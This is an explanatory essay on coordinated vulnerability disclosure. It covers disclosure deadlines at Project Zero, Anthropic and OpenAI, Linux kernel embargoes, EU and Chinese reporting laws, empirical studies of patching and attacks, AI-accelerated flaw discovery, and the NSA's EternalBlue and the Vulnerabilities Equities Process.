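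Deadlines can also distort a maker's priorities. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have fixed the flaws it reported ahead of flaws reported without a deadline. It proposes that more researchers set deadlines, so that makers go back to ranking flaws by danger. That would remove the favouritism, but a maker with too few engineers would still miss some deadlines.

### Flaws that many makers share

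A patch may have to pass through several companies before it protects anyone. When a chip maker fixes its driver, phone makers still have to build the fix into their own updates. Willis (2025) of Project Zero writes that this extra step keeps flaws open significantly longer.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company had received the report, which product it concerned and when the disclosure deadline would expire. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Phone makers and others further down the supply chain can then ask their suppliers what fixes are coming. Project Zero thinks the notices are of no real use to attackers, because all complex software has flaws. Schneier wrote in his blog post *Google Project Zero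 Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

Coordinators also disagree about how many people to tell about a flaw before it is public. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can help with a solution. This often includes makers whose products turn out not to have the flaw, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally tells only the maker responsible for the fix. In its experience, wider sharing leads to leaks, slower patches and arguments about who deserves to be included.

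Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, showed how hard a wide embargo is to keep. On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM that programs could exploit the way their chips worked to read other programs' memory. Owners could not replace all those chips, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to write workarounds. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days. But developers had to review the Linux workaround in public, and outsiders wondered why they were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down. The press worked out much of the story, and the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after Project Zero's report. The developers of OpenBSD, who had been left out, learned of the flaws only when they became public.

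### Fixing Linux in the open

A security patch for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones, can reveal the flaw it fixes, because the kernel's source code and most discussions of changes to it are public. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix.

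Linux kernel developers have traditionally released fixes for security flaws quickly and without drawing attention to them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has long argued that security flaws should be treated like any other bug. Under an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers expected about seven days to pass between report and disclosure. Under another version, they promised to keep the original report and any exploits confidential indefinitely unless the reporter agreed otherwise, so the public could see the fix without being told why it mattered.

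Linux kernel developers release security fixes quickly and without labelling them, which makes them harder to spot among thousands of other changes. This works poorly for a company that installs only updates marked as security fixes, because a patient attacker may read the code more carefully than the company does. Distributors, who package Linux for their own users, share advance warnings on a separate private mailing list and usually want a few days to test a patch. Since 2024 the kernel developers have also assigned CVE numbers themselves, but to so many fixes that having a number is little indication of how dangerous a flaw is.

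The kernel developers have moved further towards openness because of AI. In 2026 they told anyone who found a bug with AI help to "treat it as public". *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how they expanded the rule that November. The fix and a description of the bug go through the normal public process, while the code that triggers the bug goes privately to the maintainers. The security team had noticed that several researchers tended to find the same bug with AI tools, "often on the same day", so an embargo would not protect anyone.

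Embargoes also fail by accident. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to makers, seems to have sent reports of several unpatched Linux flaws to the public mailing list instead of the private one (Slashdot, *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List*, 2026). Days later, Mascellino counted six exposed flaws (*Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, 2026). One already had a working exploit that gave an attacker full control of a machine, and the developers had not yet merged a fix for it.

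### Shorter deadlines

A 90-day disclosure window became a common standard after Project Zero adopted it, and Facebook's researchers were among those who followed, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. In November 2026, both Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would shorten the window.

| | Publication | After an early patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
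|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | No separate rule | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | The date stays the same | 7-day deadline |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Publishes after the patch, with full technical details usually 30 days later | 7-day deadline |
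| OpenAI | No fixed date | Usually waits for the maker's consent | May publish without consent |

From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that customers could install the patch. It has now abolished this grace period and will no longer let the publication date depend on whether the maker has fixed the flaw. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the wait mainly gave customers a false sense of safety. Her team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

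Under the new rule, some flaws become public later than before and others sooner. In two examples from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both become public on day 90 under the new rule. The earlier a maker releases a patch, the longer its customers therefore have to install it before the details come out, and a patch released on day 89 leaves them one day.

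Makers persuaded Project Zero to shorten the deadline in stages. They warned that an immediate cut would expose customers while companies were still learning to work faster, and that some might give up on deadlines they could not meet. The team may still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already has, as a main reason for changing the timelines. The 90-day custom was based on the assumption that rediscovery was unlikely, but when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The 135-day limit that Anthropic set in April allowed 90 days for a patch and 45 more for customers to install it. Under the new rules, full details of a serious flaw patched on the last day allowed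 would normally be public after 60 days.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company may extend these deadlines by 14 days for a maker that is making progress. If a maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A person generally checks each report before Anthropic sends it, and the company tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many to one project.

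In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws after the 90-day deadline, as it had threatened to do, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. By then it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629, so leniency was understandable. But software makers have less reason to respect the new deadline if they have seen Anthropic fail to enforce the first.

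OpenAI's approach is closer to what Microsoft wanted in 2001. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent if the maker has not acted diligently. This puts some pressure on the maker, but the maker does not know when OpenAI would decide to publish.

### Reporting to governments

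Laws have begun to require manufacturers to report some flaws to the state. In the European Union, makers of connected hardware and software mostly shared such information voluntarily until the Cyber Resilience Act's first obligations took effect on 11 September 2026 (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The same duty covers severe security incidents (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026).

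The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher has reported privately and that nobody is known to be exploiting, so most coordinated disclosures can go on as before. While the law was still a draft, a group of security experts objected that it would give many government agencies early knowledge of unpatched flaws, which they could misuse or leak.

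China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, go much further. A maker must report any vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has a fix unless the authorities have assessed the case, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. A researcher in China can therefore report a flaw to a foreign company, but cannot credibly threaten to publish it if the company ignores the report.

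The ministry seems to expect early reports from finders as well as makers. On 24 November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of business programs. Apache makes Log4j, so this was ordinary coordinated disclosure. In December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

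## What disclosure does to patching and attacks

Supporters of early disclosure say it makes companies fix flaws sooner, and opponents say it helps attackers. Researchers have found some support for both claims, but most of their studies date from before 2016, when finding a flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of time.

### Faster patches

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang of Carnegie Mellon University produced much of the early evidence with several colleagues. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises one of the group's earlier studies, which used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database. Early disclosure led software makers to release patches sooner, and sooner still when CERT/CC made the disclosure. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*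 (Ozment, 2005) describes another of the group's studies, which found that immediate publication also made a maker more likely to release a patch at all.

CERT/CC did not pick its cases at random, and makers might have fixed some of those flaws quickly anyway. But Project Zero's record also suggests that disclosure speeds up patching. Makers fixed 85% of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline, though users as a whole probably gained less than this figure implies, because some makers prioritised those flaws over others.

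Arora, Telang and Hao Xu also built a mathematical model of when to disclose a flaw. In the model, a maker prefers to write its patch slowly, while the chance that an attacker finds the flaw grows every day. A deadline set by a coordinator, somewhat earlier than the maker would like, gives a better result than either permanent secrecy or immediate publication. Ozment complains that the model does not properly weigh the harm of early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery, which is the hardest part of the problem.

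### Attacks on bait computers

Arora and colleagues measured attacks using honeypots, which are computers that researchers connect to the internet as bait. A honeypot has no real users, so attacks are easy to tell from ordinary traffic. They used data from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for attempts to exploit them. Some of the flaws were still secret when the attacks occurred, so the researchers could compare secret, published and patched flaws.

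Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so there is little data for fine comparisons. The researchers first compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next, and concluded that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, while patching a published flaw removed 0.48.

These two figures seem to depend on a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the researchers counted this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the error gives quite different averages. The regression, which allows for differences between individual flaws, does not use these figures.

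| Change in attacks per computer per day | Publishing a flaw without a patch | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same comparison with the sign corrected | +0.25 | about 0 |
| Regression | +0.11 | +0.17 |

Publication increases attacks in every row of the table, though the corrected figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The table doesn't show whether a patch for a known flaw increases or reduces attacks. In a third model, which accounts for the time since publication, patching reduces attacks by about 31 a day. That is hard to believe, because even the secret flaws, the most attacked group, averaged about half an attack a day.

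When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Attackers were apparently learning from the patches.

Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at particular organisations, because attackers have no reason to single out a computer with nothing on it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws they had disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the target systems. The total number of attacks was about the same, because attackers also lost interest in those flaws sooner.

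### Zero-days before and after disclosure

Attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such cases in data from the security company Symantec, which had recorded the programs that 11 million computers downloaded from February 2008 onwards. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the download records for those files. If a computer had downloaded one before the flaw became public, someone had been exploiting the flaw as a zero-day.

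They found 18 zero-days this way, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. The true average may be higher, because the records did not go back far enough to show when some attacks began. The method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including those exploited through web pages or documents instead of programs.

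Before disclosure, attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Attackers also exploited some flaws that had not been zero-days, and 42% of these appeared in attacks within 30 days of disclosure.

The 100,000-fold increase probably overstates the harm from disclosure. It counts malicious files rather than successful break-ins, and it starts from a very low base. The method could find an early file only if Symantec's antivirus software later detected it, so it probably undercounted attacks before disclosure. Disclosure also let the existing victims protect themselves. Those victims may have been important despite being few, since attackers who keep a zero-day secret for months tend to choose their targets carefully.

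Coordinated disclosure is meant to release a patch before attacks begin. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) tested a CERT model that compares how often events happen in the order defenders want with how often they would by chance. Coordinated disclosure did better than chance, but worse than in earlier data from a single software maker.

### Rescorla's doubt

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, asked in 2004 whether researchers should look for flaws at all. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares reporting a newly found flaw with keeping quiet about it. Reporting it leads to a patch and a public notice, and attackers then exploit the flaw on machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. If one does, private attacks continue until somebody notices, and then the same public attacks follow.

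Let *p* be the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, and let *C*<sub>priv</sub> and *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the costs of the private and public attacks. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If the public attacks would cost $10 million and the private ones $2 million, *p* has to be more than 10/12, or 83%. Rescorla thought that private attacks usually did less damage because few people took part in them, and he cited an estimate that such secrets leaked after about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found much longer periods of secret use, but they also found that most zero-days hit few computers, which supports his view that private attacks do less damage.

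To estimate *p*, Rescorla checked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has few flaws left, two people searching it are likely to find the same one, and discoveries should become rarer as the program ages. He used a government-run database of published flaws to study four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. None showed a statistically significant decline in discoveries. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a program, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

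Even on assumptions that favoured disclosure, half of a program's flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years. One fitted curve implies that a given flaw takes about four years on average to be found, which means a 6% chance of discovery in any three months.

Rescorla's argument applies even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, because people would rather suffer damage later than now. Economists represent this preference by discounting future costs. Rescorla calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting a flaw now is justified only if discovery by an attacker would be at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, the difference would have to be at least 52%.

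He admitted that his data were poor, and he did not claim to have proved that looking for flaws was useless. He also left out any pressure that disclosure puts on companies to write better software, because he had found no good evidence of it. He advised putting somewhat less effort into finding routine flaws and more into helping people install patches.

### The reply from OpenBSD

Ozment, then at Cambridge, thought the database was the problem. It often gave the wrong dates for when a flaw entered a program and when somebody found it. He searched OpenBSD's source-code history to find when programmers had introduced each flaw. Two statistical models fitted the results and suggested that researchers were running out of flaws to find in OpenBSD 2.2, with about 4 left by one estimate and about 11 by the other. He also showed that different people had separately reported some of the same Microsoft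 flaws within months of each other.

Those predictions were too optimistic. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD's history instead of 30 months and found that the decline began later and was slower. It still found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting fewer flaws in the code that predated the study, which made up 61% of the lines in the newest version. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years and added the Firefox browser. It found that both became more secure, although today's programmers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

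This is good evidence against Rescorla's suggestion that the supply of flaws might be practically endless, at least for carefully maintained software. It does not fully answer his argument about costs. About 8% of the Microsoft flaws that Ozment examined had more than one independent finder. If *p* were only 8%, private attacks would have to cost about 12 times as much as public ones to justify disclosure. But Ozment could count only the finders who came forward while Microsoft was preparing a patch, so the chance of a second finder over a flaw's whole life must have been higher.

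A decline in reports can also mean that people have already found everything their current methods can find. In 2026, Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that careful review had missed.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

The older studies were done when skilled attention was scarce, and AI has since made it much more available. *The Monks and the Machine* describes how Carlini, who had worked on Anthropic's report about the OpenBSD flaw, had the company's coding tool, Claude Code, read part of the Linux kernel file by file. It found a memory flaw, present since 2003, that attackers could exploit over a network. He then did the same with Ghost, a popular publishing program that had never had a critical vulnerability. Within minutes he had found a flaw that let someone without an account read the administrators' database.

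AI also finds weaknesses in designs that nobody is using yet. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for an American standard for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Halving 128 bits of strength, for example, cuts the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

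HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com. Immediate publication worked well here because no one had deployed the scheme, so there was nothing for an attacker to break into and no patch to install.

Software in daily use is much harder to deal with. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than two and a half times as many flaws as Project Zero had in ten years. Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported, compared with 85% for Project Zero. The figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic may not hear about every patch and software makers may have had little time to deal with its latest reports. Still, maintainers who could handle a few reports a month may be unable to handle dozens.

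Bad reports also take up maintainers' time. On oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software security, Jacob Bachmeyer recalled that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they received too many worthless AI-written reports. He added that some maintainers no longer replied to invalid reports. A finder who gets no reply therefore cannot easily tell whether the maintainers rejected the report or haven't read it.

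Melissa Hathaway, a cybersecurity policy expert, argues that governments and companies will have to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. Her abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog. Automated repair would help most where maintainers know of a flaw but lack the time to fix it, though someone still has to check the patch.

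### Does an AI-found flaw deserve an embargo?

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle vulnerability reports for open-source projects, asked the oss-security list whether embargoes still made sense. His projects were getting a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop keeping them secret. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on users' conversations and pass an embargoed flaw on to other users.

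Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought the training worry was minor, because embargoes on flaws reported to such lists last at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. On the main question, he wanted to know how the flaw had been found. If a small model on a desktop computer could find it, so could many people, but a second discovery was less likely if Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. He also pointed out that dropping an embargo doesn't produce a patch. It makes maintainers abandon their other work, and he wanted to save that disruption for real emergencies.

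The argument became less polite in May. ROI AI (2026), writing to the same list from a company's sales address, called it "absurd" to publish reports before a fix, since this put maintainers under time pressure and helped attackers. Bachmeyer, who suspected he was arguing with a machine, replied that secrecy can also delay the fix, because fewer people can work on it and they have to be careful about what they say and where. If an attacker has already found the same flaw with the same tool, the embargo causes this delay without protecting anyone from that attacker. He thought a duplicate report might therefore be a good reason to end an embargo early.

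Neither ROI AI nor Bachmeyer had much data. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one project and had not heard that any were duplicates, which is weak evidence if maintainers have stopped answering. Bachmeyer relied on another maintainer's experience. The Linux security team's observation that several people often report the same bug on the same day is better evidence, but Linux is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. Small projects that few people scan may see far fewer duplicates.

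The results of Rescorla's model depend heavily on the rate of rediscovery. With his average wait of four years, a 90-day embargo carries a 6% risk that someone else finds the flaw before it ends. If the average wait were three months, the risk would be 63%, and even a 30-day embargo would carry a 28% risk. His discounting argument would also be much weaker. At the 12% rate, discovery by an attacker would have to do only about 3% more harm, instead of 52%, to justify reporting the flaw.

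Three months is only an example, and the right number surely varies from flaw to flaw. That favours something like Dahlman's approach over one rule for every AI-found flaw. But a maintainer who receives a report often does not know how much the finder spent or how many others are running the same search.

### From patch to exploit

Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting flaws, but AI also makes patches more dangerous to people who do not install them. In 2004 Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to find the flaws being fixed. Project Zero now assumes that attackers with AI models can do this almost at once. Faster analysis of patches increases *C*<sub>pub</sub> in Rescorla's formula, the cost of the attacks that follow disclosure.

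Large organisations are especially exposed because they test an update before installing it, in case it breaks something else. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* suggests that AI could shorten the wait by writing more reliable patches and testing them on a simulated copy of the organisation's systems. Defenders would then have the advantage. If testing stays slow, attackers will have a working exploit for most of the time an organisation spends deciding whether to install the patch.

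In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer spread faster than people could install patches and disrupted the internet worldwide. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while staff patched the flaw. In most serious incidents since then, intruders have used deception to get into particular organisations. Healey thinks AI may soon bring back the older kind of incident, in which one widespread flaw affects everyone at once.

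Rescorla's advice to spend more on patching therefore holds up better today than his doubts about the value of finding flaws. Researchers can no longer assume that attackers will take years to find a flaw they keep quiet about, and if they report it, the patch needs to reach users within days.

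## When governments keep vulnerabilities secret

Rescorla asked whether it does more good to report a flaw or to keep quiet about it. Intelligence agencies face the same choice, except that they can use the flaw themselves. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and tells Microsoft, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including American hospitals and the foreign ministries that the NSA spies on. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can read the ministries' files, but the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

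Rescorla's formula needs one more term to cover this. Let *V* be the value of the intelligence that the agency would lose by reporting the flaw. With *p* again the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting is worthwhile only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub> + *V*

If private attacks would cost $2 million and public ones $10 million, intelligence worth more than $2 million would justify secrecy even if an attacker were certain to find the flaw. But this calculation uses the same cost for public attacks whether the agency reports the flaw or loses control of it. The NSA's experience with EternalBlue suggests that losing control can be much worse.

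### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the code that Windows computers use to share files and printers. It could take over a machine through the network without the user doing anything, which made it well suited to a worm. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the intelligence they gained from using it was too valuable to give up.

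In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft once it knew that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries within days. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the cost at $4 billion. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, estimated that the health service in England had cancelled 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

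NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its creators, whom both governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread through company networks and destroyed data while appearing to be ransomware. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The drug company Merck alone lost about $870 million. The worldwide totals for both attacks are rough estimates, and nobody has published a full account of how they were calculated.

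### Secrecy or slow patching?

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and NotPetya 105 days after. The English health service's technology agency had told hospitals to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the computers infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available from the start. The NSA's late warning to Microsoft had therefore given most victims the chance to protect themselves.

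The years of secrecy still made the attacks worse. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and new computers would have come with it installed. Criminals would also have had to write their own exploit, but the theft gave them one that the NSA had already used for years.

The $10 billion in damage from NotPetya is harder to attribute to EternalBlue, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. A single unpatched computer could therefore put a whole network of patched ones at risk, and some of the damage would probably have occurred without EternalBlue.

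An agency can lose a secret exploit to theft, but it also risks revealing the exploit to the target by using it. In 2019 Symantec reported that a group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought that the group might have copied the tools after observing an NSA attack.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

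The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in a decision. The government created the process in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years. The intelligence agencies denied this and revealed the process to support their claim that they normally disclosed such flaws.

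They did not mention that most agencies had not followed it for the first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the news site Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). If the Post's dates are right, the NSA had EternalBlue by then, so other agencies probably had no say in the original decision to keep it.

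The Trump administration published a revised charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) described growing concern at the time about the government hoarding exploits and losing its hacking tools. The review board includes the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command, which all have uses for secret flaws. It also includes departments with more interest in defence or trade, such as Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, as well as the State Department and the White House budget office. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the National Security Council oversees the process.

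An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say whether the decision would affect them. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it normally has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. If the government learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw, the board must reconsider within one business day.

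Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It also considers how valuable the flaw is for spying or police work, whether the agencies have another way to get the same information, and how the decision might affect American companies and relations with allies.

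By default, flaws are disclosed unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The largest exception to review covers flaws that the government buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. A seller who wants to sell the same exploit to several customers will usually require a non-disclosure agreement. Agencies have to report these exclusions to the board's chair, but an exempt flaw may be just as dangerous to the public as one that the board reviews.

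### What the government has counted

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is the only published annual count. It states that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were ones the board had previously decided to keep secret. The law also requires the office to report how many of the flaws were patched, but the office said the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

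The page does not give how many flaws the government kept secret. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, the government kept about three of them secret at most. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it disclosed. This is possible, but nobody outside the government can check it, and the 90% figure leaves out everything exempt from review.

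Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risks well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to track where its code is used, because other companies build it into products such as medical devices and cash machines. An agency can usually tell what it gains from a flaw much more easily than anyone can estimate how much the flaw might harm the public.

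### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, and both supporters and critics of secrecy have cited them since. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the think tank RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined 207 exploits from a private group that develops them. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the risk of rediscovery in the first ninety days was below 1% and an average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

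Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the software that had the Heartbleed flaw. In July they estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws in Android and the two browsers were rediscovered within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They then found that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. In October they lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They also removed a section on flaws held by intelligence agencies. The July version had suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each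 year.

The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Exploit developers want flaws that will stay secret, so they have reason to avoid the obvious ones. The Harvard team studied flaws reported to software makers, in products where many researchers look for flaws to earn rewards. An agency's collection probably resembles RAND's sample more closely.

The two studies also defined rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered when it became public, while the Harvard team counted it when a second person reported it. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Once the maker patches a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, so 12.7% is not really a yearly rate. If the same flaws had stayed secret for years, more people might have found them.

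Neither study could count cases in which a foreign spy agency found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues checked five serious NSA flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak and found that one had already been used in attacks and patched. Five flaws are far too few to establish a rate, and the leaked flaws may not be typical of what the NSA held.

If a flaw has a yearly rediscovery chance of *r*, the probability that it is still exclusive after *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>:

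| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Harvard, October, treated as yearly) | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 15% (Harvard, July, low end) | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The formula treats *r* as constant, which it probably isn't. At 5.7% a year, outsiders should have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that they had found only 40%. Outsiders may have found the easier flaws first, leaving the harder ones. Some of the exploits were also newer, so outsiders had had less time to rediscover the flaws they used.

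An agency that holds many flaws faces a larger risk than the table suggests. With ten flaws and a yearly rate of 5.7%, the chance that someone else finds at least one of them within a year is 1 − 0.943<sup>10</sup>, or 44%. At a yearly rate of 15%, the chance is 80%. These figures assume the discoveries are independent, but a thief can take the whole collection at once, just as a thief could take a database of escrowed keys.

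### The arguments for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, who ran the process at the White House in 2017, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A government that reported every flaw would also give up tools that its rivals keep.

Police can also use secret flaws as an alternative to weakened encryption. They can break into a suspect's phone to read the messages, without weakening anyone else's encryption. This does less damage than requiring every messaging company to redesign its service, though everyone with the same phone stays exposed to the flaw.

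RAND's figures support keeping hard-to-find flaws secret. If only 6% of them become known in a year, reporting one prevents few attacks.

Trey Herr drew the opposite conclusion from his team's higher rate, telling CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly. Herr and Schneier accept in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017) that a modern intelligence service must have access to some flaws, but they cite WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of what can happen when those flaws go unpatched.

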